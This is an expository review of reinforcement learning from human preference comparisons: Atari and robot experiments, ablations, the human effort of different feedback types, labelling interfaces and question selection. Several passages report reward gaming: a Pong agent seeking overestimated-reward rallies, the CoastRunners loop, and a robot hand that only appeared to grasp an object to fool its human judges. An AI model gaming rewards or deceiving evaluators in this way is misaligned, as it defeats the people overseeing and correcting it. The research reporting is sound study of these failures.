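In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while dodging enemies. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to judge. An agent trained on simulated labels for clips of the same length eventually came close to the level of one trained on the score. The likely explanation, based on only one human run, is that the clips contained enough information but people had trouble seeing it. Leike and colleagues list both Qbert and Breakout as games where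 the method "failed to work at all". However, Christiano and colleagues report some success on Breakout with simulated labels, where agents reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels.

### The backflip and other new behaviours

All these tasks already had a reward, so the researchers also trained three behaviours that had none. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from about 900 answers, and Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers. Each took less than an hour of a person's time. An Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300 answers, although changes in the background confused it. Because these behaviours have no reward to measure, people have to judge the results by watching the videos.

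The team also wrote a reward function for the backflip by hand. Its six lines of code took two hours to write and produced a less elegant flip than the reward learned from human comparisons. OpenAI reports that while the person was answering questions for the learned reward, the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time.

This is the most direct comparison of the two methods in the 2017 work, but the evidence is thin. It covers one behaviour, and the team that built the comparison system also wrote the competing reward function and judged which flip was more elegant. The researchers gave the feedback for all three new behaviours themselves, so the hour of feedback came from experts who knew how the system worked and what they wanted to see. The hour also excludes the work of building the reward predictors and the labelling interface,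 but a team can reuse those, while each new task needs its own reward function. A contractor who couldn't program could not have written the six-line reward function at all. For such a person, the two-hour figure understates the advantage of comparisons, provided they could teach a backflip that way, which the 2017 work didn't test.

Rahtz's reproduction is some evidence that the method works outside the original team. He trained an Enduro agent to stay alongside other cars, using a version of the game with a time limit so that changing weather wouldn't interfere with the reward predictor. The first 500 comparisons took about an hour, or seven seconds each, roughly twice as long as the contractors needed. The whole process, including further comparisons during training, took about two and a half hours, and labelling speed was the main bottleneck. Rahtz also points out that a user's answers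 cover nearly every position a car can take on the track. The network might be memorising examples, in which case success at Enduro is little evidence of how well learned rewards generalise to new situations.

### Clips against frames, comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. They ran these tests, known as ablations, with simulated labels, so the results show what helps the learning algorithm but don't directly show what helps a person.

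One test on the robot tasks replaced clips with single frames. Performance dropped a lot, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. In general, a longer clip improved the predictors more than a shorter one, but by less per frame.

The best clip length also depends on how long people take to answer. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so cutting a clip below one or two seconds saved little effort. With longer clips, the time grew in proportion to the length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip in this proportional range and settled on 1.5 seconds for robots and 1.7 for Atari. The earlier approach of Akrour and colleagues would have required experts to watch entire runs. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier work, with less than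 ten times the human time.

Clips of 1.5 seconds give the most information per second of labelling on average, but that measure leaves out what a short clip can't show, such as whether a move in Qbert leads to trouble a few seconds later. For Atari, the researchers found that people could often judge longer clips more easily than single frames because the clips gave more context, so a game where actions take longer to have consequences may need clips longer than 1.5 seconds.

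Another ablation trained the network to predict the exact total reward of each clip, supplied by the program, instead of learning from comparisons. The team had chosen comparisons because people seemed to give them much more consistently than absolute scores, though they reported no figures for this. Although exact totals contain more information than a choice between two clips, they worked much worse on the robot tasks. The likely reason is that the size of rewards varies greatly in those tasks, which makes the totals hard to predict, while a comparison requires only the right order. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The advantage of comparisons on the robot tasks therefore comes partly from their being easier for a neural network to learn, and would exist even if people could give perfect scores.

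*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares methods by feedback time instead of number of answers, which is fairer when one kind of answer takes longer. Each sparse label took less time than a comparison, but after 20 minutes of feedback, agents trained on comparisons performed considerably better than agents trained on labels. Comparisons alone had no obvious effect on safety, measured by how often the agent strayed onto grass. After 40 minutes, only a method that collected justifications along with preferences stood out on that measure.

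### Endless rallies in Pong

The most instructive ablation gathered all the feedback at the beginning. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It kept hitting the ball back and forth in the same sequence.

A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so the early clips provide plenty of evidence that missing is bad but much less about how points are won. The predictors fit those clips well but capture only part of the true reward. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no one has judged, such as long rallies. Leike and colleagues explain that the predictors can overestimate the reward in these situations, and the agent then learns to seek them out. If a person had still been comparing clips, they would eventually have seen a rally paired with a winning shot, and their answer would have lowered the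 predicted reward for the rally.

In this respect a learned reward is no safer than a written one. The CoastRunners boat also found a loop that nobody had considered when choosing the reward. In practice, the two differ in how people fix them. A designer who sees the loop has to work out which term caused it and change the code, whereas a person comparing clips only has to prefer clips that show different behaviour. Either way, the fix takes trial and error, and someone has to keep watching the agent.

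The person comparing clips also has to be able to see the problem. More feedback would not have helped with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. OpenAI solved this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth, but a researcher first had to notice that the hand was not grasping the object.

A person has to be available to answer questions for as long as the agent trains, and much of the later research tries to reduce the number of questions. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), the agent first explores without any reward, so that it learns more from each question. Whenever the reward model changes, the system also relabels all the agent's past experience with the new rewards, so that old experience stays useful. Lee and colleagues kept people answering in real time, and found that this prevented agents from exploiting the learned reward.

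*Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts with a rough written reward and uses people's comparisons to improve on it. Five volunteers gave 400 answers, in batches of 20 spread over the first 200,000 steps, while a simulated robot learned to open a window. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, which performed poorly with so few answers. However, the volunteers saw each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so their answers may reflect those numbers as well as the robot's behaviour.

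Sometimes the agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, so people can't be asked about new behaviour. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses pairs from the recordings whose comparison would reveal most about the best policy, rather than trying to learn the reward accurately everywhere. To guard against overestimated rewards, it lowers the discount factor where its estimates of future reward disagree most, so that uncertain later rewards count for less. On some simulated robot-arm tasks, ten comparisons were enough for strong results.

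## Mental effort of comparing, rating, demonstrating and critiquing

Most methods need hundreds of comparisons, so the effort each one takes matters. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that comparisons are popular because researchers assume people find them easier to give than absolute scores. Studies seldom check this assumption. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which people gave feedback to robots. Five measured cognitive load, the share of working memory that a task takes up, two examined whether the feedback was correct, and only one did both.

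### Four ways to teach a lunar lander

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, put the assumption to a test with 144 online participants. Half of them worked with a lunar lander, a simple simulated spacecraft that has to touch down upright between two flags. The other half worked with captions for photographs. Everyone gave four kinds of input, in varying order, and answered five questions of each kind:

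- *Showing*: fly the lander with the keyboard, or type a caption.
- *Categorising*: give one video or one caption a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
- *Sorting*: choose the better of two videos or two captions, which is the comparison used elsewhere in reward learning.
- *Evaluating*: mark the best part of a flight with a slider, or the parts of a photograph that best justify its caption.

The researchers picked the simplest version of each kind of feedback and kept the buttons and controls as similar as they could. To measure mental load, they had participants watch a colour-changing circle while answering and press a key whenever it turned pink. Participants also rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale after each set of questions.

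With the lander, participants rated comparing as more effortful than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Comparing also took longer than rating or flying, and people were less confident in their answers. They presumably spent some of the extra time watching the second video. Still, they didn't find comparing significantly more frustrating, more needlessly complex or harder to use than rating. Marking the best part of a flight took the longest, and participants rated it as the most effortful, the most frustrating and the hardest to use.

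At the end, participants ranked the four kinds of input by preference. Those with the lander put flying it themselves first, comparing second, rating with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down third and marking the best part last. They preferred comparing to rating even though rating was quicker and felt easier. For captions, rating came first and comparing second.

The good result for flying the lander surprised Koppol and colleagues, who had expected effort to grow with the number of possible responses. A thumbs question or a comparison has two possible responses, while a flight of 100 steps with four controls has 4¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁶⁰. They suggest that people take shortcuts and never consider most of these flights. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later framework, still lists demonstrations among the kinds of feedback that demand more mental effort.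 Both views could be right for different tasks. Almost anyone can steer a lander with four keys, but few people could make a one-legged robot do a backflip by controlling its motors.

### Two load measures that disagreed

The reaction times did not match the effort ratings. With the lander, the only significant difference was that people pressed the key more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With captions, people reacted fastest while marking parts of the photograph, although they rated that task as the hardest.

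The two measures may disagree partly because people spent longer on the tasks they found hard. Koppol and colleagues point out that this gave them more opportunities to respond to the circle, which may have affected their reaction times. Someone who has finished looking at a photograph and is deciding which squares to mark can glance at the circle more easily than someone landing a spacecraft, who also has both hands busy. The reaction times may therefore partly reflect how continuously a task occupies the eyes and hands. The researchers also allow that unknown factors affect how much effort people think they are making. Earlier work had found a similar disagreement between the two measures.

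The study did not test the quality of the answers. The researchers trained no agents on them and judged performance only by how long people took and how confident they felt, so a participant who enjoyed flying the lander may still have crashed it. No group wrote reward functions, so the study can't show whether comparing two landings is harder than choosing weights for speed, tilt and fuel. Participants answered only five questions of each kind, so it also can't show how people feel after the several hundred answers that a robot task requires.

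### Anchoring and drift

Comparisons have advantages over absolute ratings besides feeling easier. *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2022) lists three problems with ratings. People use the same scale differently. They anchor the scale to their early experience, so someone who gives the first decent landing nine out of ten has little room left for a better one. Their standards also drift as they go along. A comparison avoids much of this because the person only has to judge which trajectory is better, without a fixed standard. Christiano and colleagues also chose comparisons because people seemed to give them more consistently than scores.

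Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, directly measured how people's ratings drift over time. They showed 90 crowdworkers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers called each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips repeated the first 100, which the researchers did not tell the workers.

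People who rated clips as good or bad gave the same answer the second time in 76.3 percent of cases. Those who scored clips from 0 to 10 repeated their exact score in only 25.2 percent of cases, but came within two points in 77.7 percent. Random good-or-bad answers would match half the time, and random scores would fall within two points of each other about 40 percent of the time. The finer scale was therefore about as stable as the coarse one if differences of up to two points are ignored.

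The average rating also shifted noticeably between the two halves for 74 of the 90 workers, and it rose for 48 of them. The robot behaved identically in both halves, so the change came from the workers. Yu and colleagues wrote a filter that corrects some of this by rescaling each person's scores according to how that person uses the scale. A robot trained on the filtered scores learned better than one trained on good-or-bad answers. No group in the experiment compared clips, so it doesn't show whether comparisons would have drifted less.

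In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested scoring against comparing, though not on trajectories. They ran seven tasks, each with 100 crowdworkers, such as guessing people's ages from photographs, estimating distances between cities and counting spelling mistakes. Some workers gave a number for each item, and others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons so they could count errors the same way for both groups.

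Direct comparisons had a lower error rate than scores in all seven tasks. The gap was large for distances between cities (17 percent against 46) and small for advertising taglines (29 against 31). The taglines had no right answer, so the researchers counted disagreements instead of errors. If people compared two items by scoring each one in their heads, the error rates should have been about the same. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing is a different mental process from scoring.

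Comparing was also faster in every task, but the items were shown in pairs, so if each item appeared in only one pair, the people comparing gave half as many answers as the people scoring. For 20 image-search results, that would be ten comparisons in 105 seconds against 20 scores in 185 seconds, or 10.5 seconds per comparison and 9.3 per score. Each comparison also provides less information than a score. The researchers therefore advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers, and using comparisons only if their error rate is low enough to make up for the lost information.

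### Teaching a robot to catch a ball in a cup

In a laboratory at Bielefeld University, Hindemith and colleagues had 30 people with little experience of robots teach Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Pepper started from a demonstration that narrowly missed the cup. One group rated each attempt from one to five stars, while the other watched two attempts and picked the better one. A session ended after five catches in a row or 80 attempts.

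Neither version learned a reward function. In the comparison version, the program took the preferred movement as its new starting point and tried two variations of it, changed in opposite directions. In the star version, it waited for ten ratings and then moved to an average of the ten movements, giving more weight to those with more stars. Because the two programs differed, the researchers also ran each one 30 times without people, replacing the human judgement with the ball's distance from the cup, as measured by two cameras.

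| Who judged, and how | Attempt with the first catch (average) | Share of attempts that were catches |
|---|---|---|
| People, stars | 36.0 | 18% |
| People, comparisons | 18.9 | 30% |
| Cameras, distances | 24.1 | 25% |
| Cameras, comparisons | 27.9 | 19% |

When people judged the robot by comparing instead of rating, it needed about half as many attempts to make its first catch. When cameras did the judging, comparing didn't bring the first catch sooner, and the robot made significantly fewer catches overall with the comparison program. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people are better at comparing than at rating, and that the program doesn't explain the difference.

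This control is good but imperfect, because the cameras gave the rating program an exact distance while people could give it only one of five values. Some of the loss with human ratings may come from this coarse scale, and a run with the cameras' distances rounded to five stars would have shown how much. People who gave stars also didn't know that the robot would change its movement only after every tenth rating. One complained that strict ratings had not changed the movement as hoped.

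The interviews contain a clear case of drift in how people rated the same behaviour. Many people in the star group said they at first gave high ratings when the ball came close to the rim, but after the first catch gave them only for catches. Nobody in the comparison group reported changing strategy.

The two groups did not differ significantly in workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, in how usable they found the system, or in the time they spent, which averaged six to seven minutes. Several people in the comparison group said the two movements were too similar or hard to judge. The comparison group also replayed movements more often. The researchers suggest that having something to compare each attempt with made participants judge more carefully, but they found no significant link between replays and the robot's success.

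### The cost of watching two trajectories

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite. Twenty non-experts spent 30 minutes rating clips of a simulated robot as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing clips, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, so each comparison took about 60 percent longer than a rating. For Cheetah, the running robot, a comparison took more than twice as long, mainly because the two clips often looked alike.

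The researchers trained agents on both sets of answers, which the lunar lander study had not done. With the same amount of human time, ratings worked about as well as comparisons for Cheetah and better for Swimmer, a snake-like robot, with seven participants on each. Participants found comparing more demanding and felt more insecure and discouraged while doing it, but they liked the two methods equally. One participant reported preferring comparisons because they were more challenging.

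The results from Pepper and from these simulated robots may be compatible. Pepper's teachers rated a gradually improving movement on a five-star scale, which could lead them to change their standards. Participants in the simulated tasks only judged behaviour as good or bad, and learning continued long after they stopped answering. The learning algorithms also differed, and both groups of participants were small.

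Comparisons take a lot of time and effort when each one takes long to watch. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave around them, such as how fast it should move and how close it should come. A questionnaire took about four minutes, and free comments, spoken or written, took about six. A full set of comparisons would have needed 153 answers, but participants had given only about 41, or one every 44 seconds, when the researchers stopped the session after 30 minutes. Participants also reported a higher workload for comparisons than for free comments on every part of NASA-TLX. Much of this burden came from asking about every possible pair. A program that selects informative pairs would need fewer answers, though Shankar and colleagues think this would still be too demanding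 for people with severe disabilities.

The effort of judging a second trajectory is also part of the argument for R4, a method that learns from ratings and is described in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). R4 takes one trajectory from each rating class, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and ranks them by the return that its current reward model predicts. It then adjusts the model to reduce the average squared difference between ranks and ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. The reward model only has to get the order of the classes right. An older method, by White and colleagues, also trains the model to predict similar returns for all trajectories in a class.

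The researchers tested R4 against three comparison methods, including PEBBLE, and the older rating method on six simulated robot tasks. They allowed each method the same number of answers. A rating and a comparison each counted as one answer, although a person would have to watch two trajectories to make a comparison and only one to give a rating. Agents trained with R4 reached a significantly higher final return than those trained with any of the other four methods on four tasks, and learned significantly faster than all of them on three. On the task of making a humanoid robot stand up, for example, R4 averaged 537 points and PEBBLE 30.

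All these answers came from a program that read the true reward. The budget rule favours comparisons in viewing time, but less so in information. A comparison is a choice between two options, so it gives one bit. In one of the walking tasks, the simulated ratings started with 16 classes, so a rating could give up to four bits. The program's scoring also never drifts, unlike that of the crowdworkers who scored the button-pressing robot. R4 did tolerate artificial errors well in a separate test that moved some ratings to a neighbouring class.

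On Cheetah, R4 also produced the better agent despite learning a reward that matched the true one less closely. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how similarly the learned and true rewards ranked trajectories, R4 scored 0.60 and PEBBLE 0.88. Yet the R4 agent earned 748 points on the true reward, and the PEBBLE agent earned 464. Each method was scored on the trajectories from its own training, which may explain some of the mismatch.

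Eight people also rated clips for R4, using scales of 4 to 12 classes that they chose themselves. With 100 ratings per person, R4 trained better agents than the older rating method on both tasks and did only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. Participants reported a low workload, averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the first three did not receive the questionnaire. No one in this experiment compared trajectories, so the evidence that R4 outperforms comparison methods comes only from simulated answers.

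## Interfaces and questions that make robot behaviour easier to compare

The people who taught Pepper and judged Cheetah found comparisons harder when the two clips looked alike. Some of the difficulty comes from the interface and the choice of clips, and researchers can change both. They can also let people say more than "left" or "right", so the reward model learns more from each answer. But richer questions take longer to answer, so a method that needs fewer questions doesn't necessarily save time.

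### A labelling interface for full robot videos

Videos of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin may last up to eight seconds, and one attempt may be faster while another is gentler. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of such videos, then interviewed them about what made the comparisons hard.

Many participants didn't know at first what to look for. One thought the robot must never knock a can over because it probably couldn't pick the can up again, but then he saw it do so and had to revise his priorities. Others couldn't say whether a path was long because they didn't know how long paths usually were. One person missed a small collision between the can and the table. Boredom was also a problem, and one participant called the task "incredibly tedious".

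The FARPLS interface keeps the two videos side by side and adds buttons that replay key moments in a loop, such as a collision or the instant the robot lets go of the can. Charts compare each trajectory's most unusual feature with the whole dataset, including features not visible in the videos, such as contact force. The system starts with pairs that differ a lot, so that people quickly learn the range of behaviour. After roughly every ten pairs it repeats an old one, then shows praise if the person's answers match or suggests a break if they differ.

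Lyu and colleagues tested this with 42 new participants. Half used FARPLS and half used the two videos with only a progress bar. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

| Group average | Videos only | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs answered the same way | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 min | 31.3 min |
| Mental challenge (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own answers (1–7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
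| Boredom (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Help with spotting relevant features (1–7) | 4.10 | 5.76 |

All the differences were significant except those in mental challenge and confidence. People who had only the videos were less consistent but about as confident, so they probably didn't realise how much they were missing. Unsurprisingly, 18 of these 21 people had ignored power use and 14 had ignored contact force, but seven had also ignored speed. The FARPLS group reported noticing all 11 features on the researchers' list, but the interface had pointed the features out to them, which weakens this evidence.

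The consistency result also has weaknesses. Only the FARPLS group received messages about their repeated answers, which may have made them more careful. FARPLS also chose which of the 435 possible pairs each person saw, while the other group got random ones, so FARPLS users may have had easier pairs. Consistent answers can also be wrong, and Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the answers.

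Was the extra consistency worth 39 percent more time? A rough calculation suggests that the two roughly cancel out. Suppose each person has a settled preference for every pair but gives the wrong answer at random with probability e. Two answers to the same pair then match with probability (1 − e)² + e². A match rate of 79 percent implies an error rate of about 12 percent, and 89 percent implies about 6 percent. In information theory, such an answer carries 1 − H(e) bits, where

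H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

This gives 0.47 bits per answer for videos only and 0.68 for FARPLS, or 2.4 and 2.5 bits per minute respectively. The calculation leaves out errors that people repeat every time, such as never considering speed. Those are the errors that keyframes and charts are most likely to prevent, so the calculation may underestimate the interface's benefit.

### Informative pairs that people can't judge

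A program could try to learn how fast someone likes to merge onto a motorway by halving the range of possible speeds with each question. It would soon be asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour is better, which is a practically useless question for a person.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a single comparison between two nearly equal trajectories gives little information about which is better. If their returns are 5.1 and 5.0, a person picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)), or 52.5 percent. It would take about 1,100 independent answers for the majority to be right 95 percent of the time. If the returns differed by 3, a single answer would be right 95 percent of the time.

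Volume removal, a common way of choosing questions, can favour pairs of trajectories that are hard to tell apart. The program keeps a set of candidate reward functions, each with a probability, and looks for the question whose answer would remove the most probability on average. If p is the overall chance that the person picks the first trajectory, the expected amount removed is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is highest when p is one half. Two identical trajectories always give a p of one half, so they get the best possible score even though the answer reveals nothing.

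Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, replaced this rule with information gain:

gain = H(p) − average of H(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chance that a person with candidate reward i picks the first trajectory. The first term measures how uncertain the program's prediction of the answer is, and the second measures how unsure the person would be. A good question has a high first term and a low second one.

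Suppose a robot hands someone a cup, and the program considers it equally likely that the person wants speed or smoothness. If two handovers are nearly identical, a person who wants speed has a 52.5 percent chance of picking the first, and a person who wants smoothness has a 47.5 percent chance. If the first is fast and jerky and the second is slow and smooth, the chances are 95 and 5 percent. Volume removal gives both questions the same top score of 0.5, but the information gain is 0.002 bits for the first question and 0.71 for the second. According to *Asking Easy Questions*, choosing questions by information gain takes no more computation than volume removal. In Bıyık and colleagues' user study, it produced easier questions and faster learning. They also worked out when further questions become redundant or too burdensome. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of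 Human Feedback* (2020), combines such questions with demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues also avoid identical clips by selecting pairs on which their predictors disagree.

Similarity can also make behaviours easier to compare. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) develops a theory in which the ease of a choice depends on the difference in value between the options divided by their dissimilarity. Two videos that differ only in whether the can hits the table are easy to compare, even if the collision matters little. A fast, rough trajectory and a slow, gentle one can be hard to compare for someone who cares about both speed and gentleness. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't capture this effect because it depends only on the difference in return.

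*Comparing Comparisons* introduces the distinguishability query, in which a person sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair is easier to compare, and then compares only that pair. The choice of pair is meant to reveal how strong a preference is, which an ordinary comparison can't do. But if a pair can also be easy because its trajectories differ in only one detail, ease is an imperfect sign of a strong preference. The person also watches up to four videos to give two answers, the same as for two ordinary comparisons. The method therefore saves human time only if judging which pair is easier is quicker or more useful than comparing the harder pair. The paper predicts that the method will reduce mental load and reports faster learning on standard benchmarks.

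Even questions that are easy to answer can make a robot frustrating to teach. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) warns that informative questions may seem arbitrary or misleading to the people who answer them. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by first narrowing the search to behaviour the person was likely to prefer, then choosing clearly different examples within that range. Fourteen people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to express emotions, ranking three behaviours at a time. Overall, they preferred the combined method to information gain alone and to narrowing alone, and they found the robot's behaviour more responsive. They also rated it easier to use than information gain (5.50 against 5.13 on a scale from 0 to 8), but the difference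 was not significant. The study measured people's impressions, not how accurately the robots learned from them.

### Changing the environment

Sometimes no pair of trajectories in a given environment reveals what a person wants. Suppose a delivery robot has to learn whether a customer cares more about short routes or about staying off asphalt. If the shortest route has no asphalt, both preferences lead to the same route. If the program covers that route in asphalt in a simulator, the two preferences lead to different routes, and one comparison can tell them apart.

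*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates this. The program draws a varied set of candidate rewards from its current estimates, plans the best trajectory for each, and picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats the process with different terrain or object positions and keeps the environment that yields the best question. An earlier program by He and Dragan also looked for revealing environments, but for designers who then had to rewrite a reward function.

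Twenty-five people tried CRED and two alternatives on a delivery task and a task where a robot arm carries coffee across a cluttered table. They answered six questions per task with each method. One alternative showed random trajectories in random environments. The other showed trajectories based on the current best estimate of the reward, with some random variation, in a fixed environment.

On the coffee task, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random environments and 0.51 with the fixed environment. On the delivery task, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. All these differences were significant except the one between CRED and random environments on the coffee task. Participants also reported the lowest workload on NASA-TLX with CRED and found its trajectories easiest to choose between, with a median rating of 6 out of 7.

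CRED only requires people to make ordinary comparisons, so its gain per question probably also saves them time, though it needs more computation. But Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, such as avoiding electronics or asphalt, and measured accuracy against numerical weights the researchers had set. People with their own, less clear preferences might find the same trade-offs harder. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features already specified in the program.

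### Asking why

A comparison rarely shows why someone preferred a trajectory. If the preferred drive was both slower and further from other cars, either could be the reason. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) therefore ask people after each comparison which feature was most responsible for their choice. Their driving simulator has seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. Naming one of the seven can give up to 2.8 bits of information, on top of the single bit from the comparison.

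The method assumes that people tend to name the feature with the largest weighted difference:

P(feature f) ∝ exp(β × w_f × |difference in f|)

where w_f is the weight of the feature and a larger β means fewer mistakes. People may also say "I don't know", and the program tries to avoid questions where that is likely.

In a pilot with a few users, adding feature questions seemed to make comparisons more accurate. The estimated β for comparisons was 1.6 without them and 5.65 with them. For a reward difference of 0.5, this means users would choose correctly 69 percent of the time without the questions and 94 percent with them. Users also believed that the questions had helped them compare. But part of the gain may come from the choice of pairs, because the program with feature questions selected drives that differed in only a few features.

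In a later lab study, participants preferred the car trained with both kinds of answer and had a better experience training it. Basu and colleagues set out to test accuracy for an equal number of questions, not equal time. Naming a feature after watching two drives probably takes only a few seconds, so a gain in accuracy per minute is plausible, but the study didn't establish one.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) let people tick several reasons for a choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They collected 350 such answers about a simulated off-road robot. The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, and the researchers added its output to a hand-written task reward. With the learned reward at the lower of two weights, the robot reached its goal without a collision in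 73.3 percent of runs, compared with 66.7 percent when the reward model was trained on choices alone. Three annotators, who didn't know which robot was which, preferred its behaviour 65.4 percent of the time and the choices-only robot's 33.1 percent of the time.

Nayak and colleagues also achieved this improvement without reasons, by training a model with a mathematical penalty on rewards that were very large or changed abruptly from step to step. It succeeded in 75.0 percent of runs, and annotators preferred its behaviour 68.3 percent of the time. At the higher weight, it beat the model trained on choices and reasons by a wider margin. Adding reasons to the penalty gave mixed results. The reasons may have helped mainly by preventing the network from fitting a small number of choices too closely, which the penalty does without taking up annotators' time. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from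 Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* gives better evidence that reasons help, because its method with justifications stood out on safety after a fixed 40 minutes of feedback.

### Corrections in words

People can also say what they would change. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a person watches one trajectory and types a remark such as "move farther from the stove". Neural networks turn the trajectory and the remark into lists of numbers, and the sum of the two represents an imagined, improved trajectory. The method then trains the reward model to score the imagined trajectory above the real one. It also trains the model to give this improvement more weight than others the person could have asked for, since they mentioned the stove and not, say,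 the speed.

Ten people taught a robot arm to fetch a spoon while avoiding a pan, giving 20 typed remarks on single videos and 20 ordinary comparisons. Remarks took 11.3 percent less time per answer on average, despite the typing, because people watched one video instead of two. Participants also gave higher ratings to the trajectories that the robot learned from their remarks, and scored the remark method 23.9 percent higher on average in the final survey.

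Still, eight of the ten found comparisons convenient, while six found remarks convenient. The time saving also excludes preparation. The researchers first had to collect 321 trajectories and 496 sentences in the same kitchen, and the robot can interpret only remarks about objects that appeared in that data. For one person teaching one task, the preparation would take far more time than it saves. In a separate study with ten people, choosing the trajectories by information gain raised survey scores by about 8 percent, but the improvement in learning was not significant.

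### Letting people name what they compare

It is hard to say whether a robot that picks up toast with its fingers is better than one that uses a spatula and drops the toast. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by asking people to name the dimensions that matter, such as hygiene or speed, and choose the better trajectory on each instead of giving an overall verdict. For the toast task, people gave 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs under 41 labels. In three other tasks on a real robot, the researchers fixed the dimensions in advance.

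In the freeform method, one reward model scores a trajectory on any dimension described in words. The robot then trains on recordings labelled with their score on each dimension, and afterwards a user can ask for behaviour that scores high on all of them. Torne and colleagues compared this with asking people for a single overall choice between the two trajectories in each pair. They tested that alternative once with the same number of pairs as the freeform method and once with about as many judgements.

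| Success rate over 20 runs | Overall choice, same pairs | Overall choice, more pairs | Named dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 43% | 19% | 81% |

The freeform method was about 1.85 times faster per judgement, because people made several judgements from one viewing. But each toast pair needed about five judgements, so a pair took roughly 5 / 1.85 = 2.7 times as long as with a single choice. The comparison with the same pairs thus gave the freeform method far more human time. The comparison with more pairs gave the single-choice method more time, and the freeform method still did better on every task. For the shorts, matching the number of judgements would have cost too much, but the researchers still spent more time collecting overall choices than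 freeform ones.

This is the strongest evidence here that richer answers can improve behaviour per minute of human time, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The bowl task favours named dimensions by design, because the robot can't learn from an overall preference which bowl a user will ask for. Without that task, the averages are 73 percent for named dimensions and 39 percent for overall choices, which covered more pairs. Three of the paper's four authors helped collect the data and preferences, and people new to the method might name less useful dimensions.

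Keeping the scores separate may matter as much as collecting them. In a simulated task where a robot had to put away two objects in the right order, the full method succeeded in 84 percent of runs. A version that averaged the scores into one number succeeded in 18 percent, but it also used a different training method. A robot trained on the same number of overall choices succeeded in 79 percent. The named dimensions therefore saved labelling time here but barely improved the result.

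## What people judge when they compare two stretches of behaviour

Asking people to compare trajectories on a specific quality, such as hygiene or speed, makes their answers less ambiguous. Most methods collect only a choice between two clips, so researchers have to assume what the person was judging. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people in effect add up the rewards within each clip. But when a clip stops, people can often see what is about to happen, and this may affect their choice.

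Knox and colleagues (2022) describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and drives towards the wall, and the clip stops just before a bad crash. In the second, the car is about to crash when the clip starts but ends up with only a scrape. They suspect that most people would prefer the second clip.

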